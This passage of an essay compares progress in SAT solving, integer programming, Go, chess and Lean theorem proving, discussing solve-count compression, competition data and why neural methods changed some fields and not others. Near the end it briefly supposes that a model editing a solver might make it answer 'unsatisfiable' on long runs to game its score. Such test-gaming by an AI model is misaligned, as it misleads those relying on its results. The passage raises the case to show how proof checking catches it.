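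This is one of the clearest cases of Hooker's lottery in the solver fields. PDLP was almost four times slower than the barrier method on an ordinary processor, but its descendant H-PDLP won easily on a graphics processor. Part of the difference comes from H-PDLP's improvements to the algorithm. Algorithms alone have been improving quickly. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports that the average time on the same 383 problems at low accuracy fell from 11.1 seconds for an early graphics-processor version to 4.4 seconds for the new one.

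Whether the field's curve jumped depends on the accuracy a user needs. Koch's team measured combined progress from hardware and algorithms at about 30 percent a year. At that pace, an eightfold gain equals roughly eight years of progress, and a 2.3-fold gain equals about three. Either gain, arriving in one release, would have been less than ten years of progress but more than the usual yearly step. The gains came over about five years of successive versions, the first of which lost to the incumbent on most problems. That looks like a newcomer overtaking an incumbent, with a visible bend in the curve but no sudden break.

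Integer programming has benefited less so far. A branch-and-bound search solves thousands of linear programs that each differ slightly from the one before, and the simplex method can restart from the previous corner and finish in a few steps. A first-order method usually stops at a point that isn't a corner, and moving from there to a corner, a step called crossover, can take a long time. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes comparisons with crossover switched off, including for Gurobi, so they measure only the first part of what an integer programming solver needs. The speed-ups should matter most for problems where the first linear program takes most of the time, and Koch's team found a few of these among the hardest in MIPLIB.

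### What took so long

Linear programming weakens the hardware explanation in one respect. Nvidia opened its graphics processors to general programming in 2007, and the basic method behind PDLP dates from around 2010. The hardware and the idea were both available for about a decade before anyone combined them into a competitive general-purpose solver. Slow growth in ordinary processors can't account for that delay. The more likely reasons mostly have to do with incumbents. Developers already had excellent methods for ordinary processors, customers expected accurate answers, and few people thought that matrices made up mostly of zeros would run well on graphics processors.

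SAT could be in the same position now, with a good method for graphics processors that nobody has built yet. One theoretical reason to doubt this is that propagation is P-complete. If many processors could speed it up dramatically on every formula, they could do the same for every problem that has an efficient sequential algorithm, which most computer scientists think is impossible. But linear programming is also P-complete, and graphics processors still help with practical problems, partly because many users accept a slightly inaccurate answer. A SAT solver can't accept one, because an assignment that fails even one clause is not a solution.

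Researchers have been running propagation on graphics processors since at least 2015 without beating watched literals, whereas the first serious attempts at large-scale linear programming with PDLP succeeded within a few years. That makes it somewhat more likely that the obstacle in SAT is the problem itself. The remaining possibility is a method that doesn't rely on long chains of propagation. It would have to find solutions and also prove unsatisfiability, which the gradient-based solvers can't do.

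## Do counts of solved problems hide real jumps?

The case that SAT solving had no break after 2012 rests mostly on counts of solved problems, which rise only slightly when solvers get much faster. A solver ten times faster than its predecessor might solve only 40 more of 400 competition problems, which could be mistaken for an unusually good year. So SAT solving could have had a real jump that the counts don't show clearly.

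### Why a large speed-up adds few problems

Suppose a solver needs c·bⁿ seconds for a problem of size n, where c and b are constants and b is greater than 1. With a time limit of L seconds, the largest size it can handle is log(L/c) / log(b). If the solver becomes s times faster, that size rises by a fixed amount, log(s) / log(b).

For example, suppose c is a thousandth of a second and each extra unit of size lengthens the run by 10 percent, so b = 1.1. Within a 5,000-second limit, the solver can then handle problems up to about size 162. A solver twice as fast reaches about 169, one ten times as fast reaches 186, and one a thousand times as fast reaches 234.

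Competition problems differ in much more than size, but their running times also cover many powers of ten. If 40 of 400 problems fall into each tenfold band of running time near the limit, such as 500 to 5,000 seconds and 5,000 to 50,000 seconds, a tenfold speed-up solves 40 more problems because it brings one more band under the limit. A twofold speed-up solves 40 × log₁₀(2), or about 12 more.

Total running times give a rough check on the figure of 40. If problems are spread evenly over the bands, with d in each, those between 500 and 5,000 seconds take about 1,950 seconds on average, those in the band below take a tenth of that, and so on. The solver therefore takes about 2,170 × d seconds in total on the problems it solves. In the rerun of old solvers by Biere and colleagues, the 2019 winner took 240,050 seconds on the 2022 problems it solved, which implies about 110 problems per band.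 The 2025 competition winner's scores imply about 80.

So on these sets, a twofold speed-up should add 24 to 33 problems instead of 12. Compression is real but milder than in the example with 40 problems per band. The estimate assumes that the band just beyond the limit holds as many problems as the one just inside it, but it may well hold fewer.

### Reading a cactus plot

Solver researchers usually compare programs with a cactus plot, which has one curve per solver showing how many problems it finishes as the time allowed increases. Traditionally, the number of problems is on the horizontal axis and time is on the vertical axis, so a better solver's curve lies further to the right. Biere's group also plots the same data with the axes swapped, so a better solver's curve is higher.

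Suppose a solver needs 2, 30, 400, 4,000 and 40,000 seconds for five problems. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, it solves four. A version ten times faster needs 0.2, 3, 40, 400 and 4,000 seconds, so it solves all five. If we plot the number of problems solved against time on a log scale, the horizontal distance between the two curves is a factor of ten everywhere. A solve count measures only the vertical distance at the time limit, which is one problem.

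Each curve shows its solver's problems in order from fastest to slowest. The hundredth problem on one curve may therefore differ from the hundredth on another, and two solvers with nearly identical curves can be good at quite different problems.

### SAT Competition 2025

In the 2025 results, the gap between the top two solvers on satisfiable problems looks much larger by PAR-2 than by solve count. Codel and colleagues report that the winner, a Kissat variant called AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 173 problems with a PAR-2 of 716 seconds, while the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 163 with a PAR-2 of 1,397 seconds. The winner solved only 6 percent more problems, but its PAR-2 was about half the runner-up's.

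Most of the PAR-2 gap comes from ten extra timeouts. PAR-2 averages running time over the satisfiable problems and counts each unsolved one as 10,000 seconds, so ten timeouts add 100,000 seconds to the total. Codel's team doesn't give the number of satisfiable problems, but the scores imply it is between 173 and 186, since a higher number would make the winner's total running time negative. The ten timeouts therefore account for 538 to 578 of the 681 points between the two solvers, or roughly 80 to 85 percent.

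The rest of the gap comes from running times on the problems each solver finished. Assuming 173 satisfiable problems, the winner averaged 716 seconds per solved problem and the runner-up 869. Assuming 180, the averages would be about 340 and 500, so the published scores aren't enough to determine how much faster the winner was. The PAR-2 ratio is so large partly because the winner left few satisfiable problems unsolved, so each of the runner-up's failures had a large effect on the ratio.

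Of the 400 problems, the winner solved 327 and Kissat-public 321, with PAR-2 scores of 2,265 and 2,423. Kissat-public's six extra timeouts account for 150 points of the 159-point gap, so PAR-2 adds little to the solve count here. The winner's lead came entirely from satisfiable problems. By subtraction, it solved 154 unsatisfiable ones, against 158 for Kissat-public and 161 for CaDiCaL, the best entrant on that half. With 80 problems per band, a gain of six corresponds to a uniform speed-up of about 19 percent.

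### Thirty-two times the computing power in 2026

The 2026 competition had tracks for 1, 32 and 800 cores. SAtRes, the Karlsruhe group behind the parallel solver Mallob, reports how many problems the winners solved.

| Track | Winner | Cores | Limit (seconds) | Core-seconds allowed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 300 |
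| Cloud | mallob-quick | 800 | 200 | 160,000 | 301 |

The 800-core system had 32 times the core-seconds of the main-track winner and solved 25 more problems, a gain of 9 percent. It had five times the core-seconds of the 32-core system and solved one more problem. But it reached its total in 200 seconds, while the main-track winner had 5,000. An engineer waiting for an answer would care a lot about that difference, which the solve count doesn't reflect.

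The comparison depends on all three tracks using the same problems. SAtRes describes Mallob as solving more inputs than any other system, which suggests that the tracks used the same problems but doesn't confirm it. Froleyks and colleagues report that the parallel track used the main-track problems in the 2020 competition.

The solvers have much in common. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti et al., 2026) describes a system that runs many copies of Kissat's search at once, lets them exchange learned clauses and adds a few threads of local search. Before and during the search, it also simplifies the formula with Kissat, breaks symmetries with satsuma and simplifies it with Kissat again. The main-track winner also combined satsuma and Kissat.

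The SAT Competition's conditions favoured the parallel system. Main-track solvers had 32 gigabytes of memory, while parallel solvers ran on a rented Amazon machine with 256 gigabytes. Main-track solvers, unlike parallel ones, also had to produce a proof for every unsatisfiable formula. So extra computing power alone probably contributed fewer than 25 problems.

A 32-fold speed-up might add more than 25 problems. Eight hundred cores never work 800 times as fast as one, because some duplicate each other's work and clauses take time to travel between machines. The small gain reflects this waste as well as compression, and the counts don't show how much each contributes.

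### Why counts from different years do not form a trend

The main-track winner solved 327 problems in 2025 and 276 in 2026. The drop doesn't mean that SAT solvers got worse, because the problems had changed. It is easier to mistake a higher count for progress. On satisfiable problems, the 2024 winner solved 153 with a PAR-2 of 1,271, according to Heule and colleagues. The 2025 winner solved 173 with a better PAR-2 of 716, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the 2025 solvers ran on different problems and on a different computer cluster with about a quarter of the memory.

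Biere's reruns show how much the choice of problems affects the count. On the same machine and with the same limit, the 2021 winner solves 284 of the 400 problems from 2022 but only 223 of the 400 from 2023. That drop of 61 is about as large as the total gain from the 2015 winner to the 2021 winner on the 2022 problems.

Organisers also filter by difficulty, which removes past progress from the score. For the 2020 competition, Froleyks and colleagues received 1,260 new problems and discarded those that MiniSat could solve within ten minutes. They drew 300 from the remaining 1,012, at most 14 per author, and added 100 from earlier competitions. They wanted enough hard problems to separate the best solvers.

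MiniSat is at least a fixed reference from year to year, but other filters change as solvers improve. The rule for medium-difficulty problems in SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* depends partly on what the team's own solver can finish, so a better solver lets harder problems qualify.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition went further in 2026, because many problems had taken very little time to solve the year before. CRIL limited easy problems to 20 percent of the selection and judged difficulty by how the 2025 solvers did. If solvers generally improve one year, more problems count as easy the next year, and the organisers replace some of them with harder ones. If organisers always chose problems so that the best solver finished about 70 percent of them, the best solver's count would stay near 280 of 400 even if solvers doubled in speed every year.

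Planning has a stronger reason to renew its problems. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, summarises a 2025 talk by the planning researcher Malte Helmert. He said that the main difficulty in planning is adapting to unseen domains, so a domain is of no further use to the competition once it is public. Changing the problems keeps contests fair, but it also means that the winning scores can't serve as a historical record.

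### Do running times show a jump that counts miss?

Because the count of solved problems grows with the logarithm of speed, it compresses ordinary yearly gains as much as exceptional ones. On the 2022 problems, the winners' count rose by 44 between 2012 and 2019, then by 31 in 2020 alone. At 110 problems per band, the first gain corresponds to a 2.5-fold speed-up over seven years, or about 14 percent a year, and the second to a 1.9-fold speed-up in one year. The 2020 step equals nearly five years of earlier progress, whether measured in problems solved or in speed. The 14 percent rate is close to the 13 percent a year that Grace found in running times from 2007 to 2009.

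A straight line through speed itself would give a different answer, but it fits badly when speed grows by a percentage each year. On that line, even an ordinary 14 percent gain in 2020 would have counted as about 1.6 years of progress. The actual 2020 step of 2.3 units would equal more than ten years of progress, because the 2012 to 2019 winners would have gained about 0.22 units a year, starting from 1. After subtracting the year that passed, the step would fall just short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

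These conversions assume that every problem speeds up by the same factor, but real gains are uneven. In the main optimisation track of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), where each solver had an hour per problem, one hybrid solver finished 354 of the 585 problems and ranked sixth, while UWrMaxSat-SCIP finished 348 and ranked second. The PAR-2 scores imply that the hybrid averaged about 700 seconds on the problems it solved and UWrMaxSat-SCIP about 150. Ranking by solve count would have reversed their order and missed this nearly fivefold difference in average time, although the two averages cover somewhat different problems.

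*Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2026) reports even larger differences between problem families. It compares Mallob's SAT engine on 3,072 cores with a single-core Kissat variant on problems from the 2021 competition, leaving out those that took Kissat less than a minute. In one family, where the task is to find a way to break a graph into a tree-like structure, the speed-ups range from 3 to 13. On five unsatisfiable formulas about perfect matchings (ways to pair up all the vertices of a graph), the speed-ups are 119, 413, 12,439, 108,593 and 217,099.

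The last three speedups exceed the number of cores, so the parallel system must have found a much shorter route to a proof. Even if the parallel system needed only a tenth of a second for the last formula, Kissat would have needed about six hours. With a 5,000-second limit, this formula would add one to the count of solved problems.

A new method could therefore transform one family of problems and barely change a competition score. The jump in vision was broader, with accuracy improving on photographs in general, and a jump that broad would be hard to miss in the counts. A thousandfold speed-up on all problems would cover three bands, adding 120 solved problems even at 40 per band. At the much lower rate suggested by the 2026 tracks, about 17 problems for every tenfold increase in core-seconds, it would still add about 50. No winner between 2012 and 2022 gained more than 31 on the 2022 problems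 in one year. Compression could easily hide a doubling of speed in an ordinary year, but not a thousandfold speed-up.

Direct measurements of running time after 2012 are scarce. Converting the SAT Museum's data into PAR-2 gives 5,540 for the 2012 winner, 4,475 for the 2019 winner and 3,725 for the 2020 winner. The drop from 2019 to 2020 again equals nearly five years of progress at the 2012 to 2019 rate. This is a weak check, because timeouts make up 83 percent of even the 2020 winner's total. Integer programming provides better evidence, because Mittelmann and Koch's team measured speed directly. Their timings showed no sign of an acceleration hidden by solve counts, though each compared only two dates.

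Compression also doesn't distinguish the solver fields from the others. Thompson and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern in chess and Go ratings, yet Go programs still made sudden gains. Compression explains why solver progress looks small on a chart, but not why it was steady.

### When the metric creates the jump

The choice of score can also produce a jump where the underlying ability improved smoothly. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities" in language models, meaning tasks that small models fail almost completely and models above some size suddenly do well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the choice of score can produce such jumps.

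Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer, where a token is a word or part of a word, and an answer counts only if all ten tokens are right. Suppose also that each increase in model size halves the error rate per token, and that errors are independent.

| Model size | Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 4 | 95% | 59.9% |
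| 5 | 97.5% | 77.6% |

The error per token falls by the same factor at every step, but the score for whole answers starts near zero and then climbs steeply. With only a hundred test questions, the smallest model would probably score exactly zero.

Schaeffer's team tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. When they replaced exact-match accuracy with a count of the changes needed to correct the answer, the sharp rise became a smooth one. With a larger test set, they also found that the smaller models had been scoring above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and a strict multiple-choice grade. The team also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image networks by scoring them more strictly.

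Wei replied that people often care about the exact answer. A sum that is wrong by one digit is still wrong, so a jump in exact accuracy is a real change for anyone using the model. Du and colleagues (2024) challenged the claim more directly, reporting that on some tasks performance stayed at chance until the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a threshold, even with smooth scores.

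Wei's objection is compatible with Schaeffer's arithmetic. A smooth score can make progress easier to forecast, but only if someone knows beforehand which smooth quantity the exact score depends on and how high that quantity must be. Du's result is a bigger problem for Schaeffer's account, since it suggests that some sharp changes don't come from the scoring. Schaeffer's evidence supports the claim that many reported jumps depended on the score, but it can't show that all of them did.

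A solve count is also a pass/fail score. Under a 5,000-second limit, a solver that cuts its time on one problem from 5,100 to 4,900 seconds turns a failure into a success. Competition sets mix problems whose running times span many powers of ten, so these switches average out and the total rises slowly. But if one entrant submitted 20 problems that all took between 5,500 and 9,500 seconds, doubling the solver's speed would solve all 20. A solve count can therefore hide a large gain or exaggerate a small one, depending on how widely the problems differ in difficulty.

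## Why did Go, chess and formal mathematics change when solver competitions did not?

Go, chess and formal mathematics have exact rules, as SAT does. A program can list legal moves or try proof steps, then check who won the game or whether the proof is valid. Yet neural networks are now part of the strongest programs in all three fields. The change was very large in Go, modest in chess and fast in formal mathematics. These differences help to separate the five explanations, because the fields differed beforehand in how much data, engineering and guidance that took little compute they had.

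### Go had no cheap way to judge a position

A chess program can get a rough idea of who is ahead by adding up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3 and a queen 9. In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a 19 by 19 board and score mainly by surrounding empty points. Counting stones is almost useless, because the survival of a group of twenty stones can depend on a fight that ends thirty moves later. Most territory stays unsettled until late in the game.

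In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a Go programmer would have to either formalise the principles of good strategy or design a program that learns, and that these principles are "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" (quoted in Diamond, 2016, *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*). For about forty years programmers mostly tried to formalise the principles. Albert Zobrist's 1968 program estimated each side's influence over nearby points and could just beat a beginner. In 1998 very strong players could still beat programs after giving them a head start of 25 to 30 stones. The algorithms of the time gained little from faster computers.

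In 2006 researchers found a way to judge Go positions without a hand-written evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end, where the score is exact, and uses the share of wins as the position's value. It then spends more of its time on the moves that look best. This gave Go programs exact feedback, but only on games that no sensible player would have played. A SAT solver that guesses badly runs into a conflict and learns a clause from it, but a Go program that misjudges a position gets no such correction because it can't search the real game to its end.

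The new method benefited from faster machines, and the handicaps shrank. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, was given a nine-stone head start and beat a professional. In 2013 the program Zen beat a top professional after a head start of three stones. That is a gain of six stones in five years, slightly faster than the long-run average of about one stone a year that AI Impacts gives.

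AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March. It kept the tree search and added two deep networks, one trained on human games to suggest moves and one to estimate who would win. AlphaGo Zero (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) dropped the human games and the random playouts. It learned only by playing itself, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

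Silver and Hassabis put the older Go program Crazy Stone at an Elo rating of about 1,900, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3,100, the one that beat Lee at 3,700, and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000. In a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky about forecasting AI, Paul Christiano estimated how many years ahead of the earlier trend this was. He assumed that programs had been improving by about 200 points a year and that the strongest version was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware AlphaGo used during play, and some more because playing against versions of itself tends to inflate a program's rating. This left seven to nine years, although his overall best guess was ten.

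Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI progress to be much more sudden than Christiano does, distrusted the stone as a unit because someone might have chosen it after the event to make the event seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. The choice of scale does matter. Thompson and colleagues report an average gain of only 84 points a year, but they use the European Go Federation's ratings, in which one amateur rank is worth 100 points. DeepMind's scale gives about 230 points to a stone, so it would be a mistake to divide 3,200 by 84 and get 38 years.

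Most of Go's break from the trend came after AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui. By Christiano's estimate, the version that beat him was four or five stones stronger than the programs of about four years earlier, which is close to the old trend. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), written just before the Lee match, gives reasons to discount even that gain. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program, and a team of 15 to 20 people built it. Its smallest reported version, with one graphics processor, would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Programs at Facebook and elsewhere were also improving fast with neural networks before AlphaGo's win became public. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend to superhuman play within four years, which was one year off.

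These arguments are fair about 2015 but don't cover later programs. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 graphics processors, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's own AI chips and was some 2,000 rating points stronger. Training took far more computing power than playing with the finished network. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, says that the open-source program KataGo holds a strong amateur rank of 5 dan on a single processor core, looking at one line of play per move. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters.

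Christiano also stresses that few people had worked on Go programs, which left a lot of room for a well-funded team. This supports the explanation from incumbents, but the shortage of people is hard to separate from the lack of a usable way to evaluate positions, a problem that hobbyists and small teams had been stuck on for decades.

### Chess had a good evaluation and then got a better one

Chess programs, by contrast, started with hand-written evaluations that their developers had refined for decades. These covered material, pawn structure, king safety and much else, and developers checked each change by playing thousands of test games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. The only notable jump, worth four years of progress, came in 2008, when the strong program Rybka 3 and a faster test computer arrived on the list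 at about the same time.

In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero, had beaten Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, by 28 wins to 0 with 72 draws. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Critics objected that the time limit and settings had held Stockfish back. AlphaZero also needed Google's chips, and a network of its size would be far too slow on a home computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports a speed of 9.2 million positions a second for a desktop machine used for one of the main rating lists, which leaves about a tenth of a microsecond per position.

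Yu Nasu solved this problem in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. His design, NNUE, relies on the fact that a move changes very little of the board. Stockfish adopted it in August 2020.

The network's inputs are yes/no statements of the form "my king is on this square and there is a piece of this kind on that square". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of non-king piece (five for each colour), there are 40,960 such statements for each player. At most 30 are true at once, because a board has at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Each statement has its own column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns of the true ones.

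Moving a knight from g1 to f3 makes one statement false and another true on each side. Stockfish subtracts one column and adds another, which takes 512 additions or subtractions per side and 1,024 in all. Recomputing from scratch with 30 pieces on the board would take 15,360. When a king moves, the program must recompute that player's side, but most moves are not king moves. The small remaining layers turn the 512 numbers into 32, then 32 again, then one score, with about 17,400 multiplications of small whole numbers. A modern processor core can do 32 of these with one instruction.

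Even so, the network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish searched per second, though the exact slowdown depended on the processor. In the developers' tests, the new version was about 90 Elo points stronger than the old one at the same time limit, both in fast games on one core and in slower games on eight. A 90-point lead means scoring about 63 percent. In a LessWrong discussion of chess progress, the commenter Hippke estimates that doubling the computing power gives an engine about 70 points at normal speeds, though another commenter thinks that's on the high side. If Hippke is right, Stockfish lost about 70 points from the slowdown and gained about 160 from better evaluation. The network was fast enough to meet the break-even condition from the discussion of fast search.

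The network's gain of 90 points was large for a single change, but Stockfish was already improving quickly. The same commenter estimates that it gained about 700 points over some eight years on constant hardware, or 88 a year, so the network's gain equaled roughly one year of progress. It equaled 1.8 years at the 50 points a year that AI Impacts gives for chess programs over four decades, and 2.4 years at the 37.6 points a year given by Thompson and colleagues. Stockfish's developers measured their gains by playing versions against each other, which tends to exaggerate the differences, but this affects the 700 points as well as the 90.

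Chess adopted neural networks without a large break in its progress curve. In 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation because the network had made it unnecessary. The old evaluation had helped train the first networks, which learned to predict the scores Stockfish gave to millions of positions after a moderately deep search.

Comparing chess with Go counts against two of the explanations. Both games allow unlimited practice by self-play, and in both games a program can't check whether a midgame position is winning. If either fact were enough to produce a jump, chess should have had one as large as Go's. Unlike Go, chess already had a good rule for judging positions that was fast to compute.

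### Proofs in Lean

Formal mathematics is the harder case for the idea that exact checking protects classical search from deep learning. Lean is a proof assistant, like Isabelle and Coq. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a precise language. The proofs are usually sequences of commands, called tactics, that simplify what remains to be proved. A small program called the kernel checks the result and rejects any proof with a wrong step. SAT competitions that require proofs of unsatisfiability have a similar safeguard.

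A prover's choices, however, are far less limited than a SAT solver's. A SAT solver working on a formula with 300 variables has at most 600 possible next guesses, since each variable can be true or false. A bad guess wastes time, but the solver can work through the list and must finish eventually. The proof that a² + b² is at least 2ab for all real numbers a and b takes one line once someone thinks of multiplying out (a − b)², which is never negative. But (a − b)² doesn't appear in the statement, so the person or program has to come up with it, and might equally have tried (a + b)², (a − 2b)² or any other expression. With 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷ strings of length ten, and the useful expression could be longer than that.

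No rule as quick to compute as "prefer the variables in recent conflicts" works on an endless list of expressions. A language model suits this task because it has learned from a large amount of human mathematics which expressions people tend to write in similar situations. The model's speed hardly matters when the alternative is to search an endless list, and Lean itself can take anywhere from milliseconds to seconds to run a tactic. First-order provers are somewhere in between. They also face infinitely many possible terms, but their inference rules work out the needed term by matching clauses the prover already has, and the pool to choose from is finite at every step.

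### From 2021 to 2026

The usual benchmark was miniF2F, a set of 488 competition and textbook problems that OpenAI researchers released in 2021, half of them reserved for testing. OpenAI's model proved 29.2 percent of the test problems in Lean, with eight attempts at each. In 2022 a group at Meta combined a language model with a search modelled on AlphaZero and reached 41 percent. DeepSeek then published a series of provers, and in July 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved nearly all the problems.

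| Date | System | Test problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI's GPT-f | 29.2% |
| 2022 | Meta's HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the systems had very different numbers of attempts, up to 8,192 per problem for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Taken at face value, the score rose by about 11 points a year from 2021 to August 2024 and then by 36 points in a year. By AI Impacts' formula that is a discontinuity of only about two years, so this looks more like a sharp acceleration than a jump. The score also can't exceed 100%, so it can't show what the best systems could do beyond the test.

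The change is clearer in harder contests. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. A year later, Seed-Prover and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, each ended up with Lean proofs of five of the six 2025 problems.

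In December 2025, Axiom's prover solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, an exam for North American undergraduates on which the median score is often close to zero, though it kept working on some of them after the exam had ended. In January 2026, the open system Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all twelve. It used a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.5, with tools for running Lean and searching its library, instead of a model trained only for proving. Early in 2026, Math Inc. reported that its system Gauss had completed a Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, a project that mathematicians had started by hand. Gauss formalised a known proof rather than finding a new one, but that proof is far longer than any competition answer.

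### Where the training examples came from

Lean was short of training examples too. Its main library, mathlib, contains about 200,000 theorems, all written by people. They are good for learning what Lean proofs look like, but there are far too few of them for the kind of practice AlphaGo Zero got from millions of games.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof got around this. The model first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 individual proof steps taken from mathlib. A second language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into many Lean versions each, producing about 80 million formal statements without proofs. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching over tactics, Lean checked the attempts, and the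 model trained on the successes. It could then handle harder statements in the next round. For the hardest olympiad problems, it also generated large numbers of variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

Checking makes poor translations tolerable. If the translator gets a problem slightly wrong, the result is a different problem, and a proof of it is still correct and still useful practice. If the mistranslated statement is false, the system can prove its negation. DeepSeek's first prover, also from 2024, did the same to avoid wasting time on false statements. Developers still have to filter out statements that are trivially true because their assumptions contradict each other. The checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still translated the olympiad problems by hand.

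The theorem about generated problems that limited labelled examples in SAT also doesn't apply to this method, since the system doesn't need to know the answers in advance. SAT has an exact checker too, and random formulas are easy to generate, but it lacks the equivalent of a million problems written by people for other people, covering the same kinds of reasoning as the test. Human mathematics gave the provers training problems close to those users wanted solved, and the checker let the provers practise on them.

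Much of the progress in Lean probably came from better language models in general, rather than from exact feedback. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, 35 points out of 42, with proofs in ordinary English that no program checked. Exact checking makes a model's guesses safe to use, so a prover can fail thousands of times before it finds a correct proof, just as a SAT solver can guess a million times a second.

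### The explanations against six fields

For each field, the table shows whether each explanation correctly predicted if learned methods would sharply speed up progress. They did in Go and Lean proofs, but not in SAT, integer programming and first-order proving, where the 2026 competition showed adoption without a clear jump, or in chess, where the gain amounted to a year or two of progress. The predictions use only what people could have known before networks arrived. Otherwise the hardware explanation would be right by definition, since any field that adopts neural networks starts using graphics processors.

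| Field | Sharp change? | Exact checking rewards fast search | Scarce training problems | Strong incumbents | Hardware that networks don't use | Scores compress gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Chess | No | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Lean proofs | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| SAT | No | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
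| Integer programming | No | Right | Right | Right | Right | No prediction |
| First-order proving | No | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The hardware explanation wrongly predicts no change in Go or formal mathematics, since Go programs and Lean both ran on ordinary processors. The scarce-problems explanation fails for Lean because translation removed the shortage, though someone who had foreseen the translation would have predicted the change correctly. The compression explanation makes no prediction for integer programming, where Mittelmann and Koch's team timed solvers directly.

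Whether deep learning changes a field seems to depend on how well the existing fast rules choose the next step, which is only loosely related to how long people have worked on them. A decade of work on hand-made features had left vision programs far behind people, and decades of work on evaluation had left Go programs 25 stones behind. The strength of established methods fits the outcome in every field in the table, but image and speech recognition also had strong established methods and changed anyway.

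The explanation that fits best is that progress sped up sharply where no quickly computed rule chose well among the options and a program could generate plenty of practice that resembled the real task. Both conditions held for Go and, after translation, for Lean. Chess had the practice but already had a good rule. SAT has good rules for choosing variables and little suitable practice. Integer programming has suitable practice only within single applications, which is where its largest gains came. First-order provers fit least well, because "oldest" and "shortest" are crude rules for choosing a clause, although varied schedules of hand-written strategies make up for much of that when there is time.

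There are good reasons to doubt this result. Six fields is a small sample, and the fields aren't independent. Vampire contains a SAT solver, and AlphaProof took its search from AlphaZero. Each field has a yes/no outcome, so an explanation that matched at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of fitting all six. Five explanations, plus every pair of them joined by "and" or by "or", make 25 candidates. If all 25 matched at random and independently of each other, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one fitted all six fields.

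This explanation was also fitted to the cases after the fact. The old rules in Go are easy to call poor now that networks have beaten them, although the handicaps were visible at the time and are some independent evidence that the rules were poor. SAT has no human players to compare with, so nobody can tell in the same way whether its rules for choosing variables are good or whether a much better one could still be found.

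## What happens when language models write the solver instead of guiding it?

One way to find out whether SAT solvers could have much better rules is to have a program look for them. In design-time learning, a language model can do this by proposing changes to a solver's code, such as a new rule for when to restart the search, and keeping each change that improves the solver's score on a few hundred benchmark problems.

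Certificates make this safe without anyone having to trust the new code, or even read it. Suppose a change made the solver answer "unsatisfiable" whenever a search ran long. Many of those answers would be right, because many hard competition formulas are unsatisfiable. But the checker would reject every one of them, because the solver would have no proof.

Two explanations for SAT's steady progress are weaker when a language model writes the solver. The slowness of neural networks no longer matters, because the finished solver never calls the model. The shortage of realistic problems matters much less, because the model learned to program from public code and text. The benchmark problems are needed only to score changes, and a few hundred formulas are enough to rank two versions of a solver.

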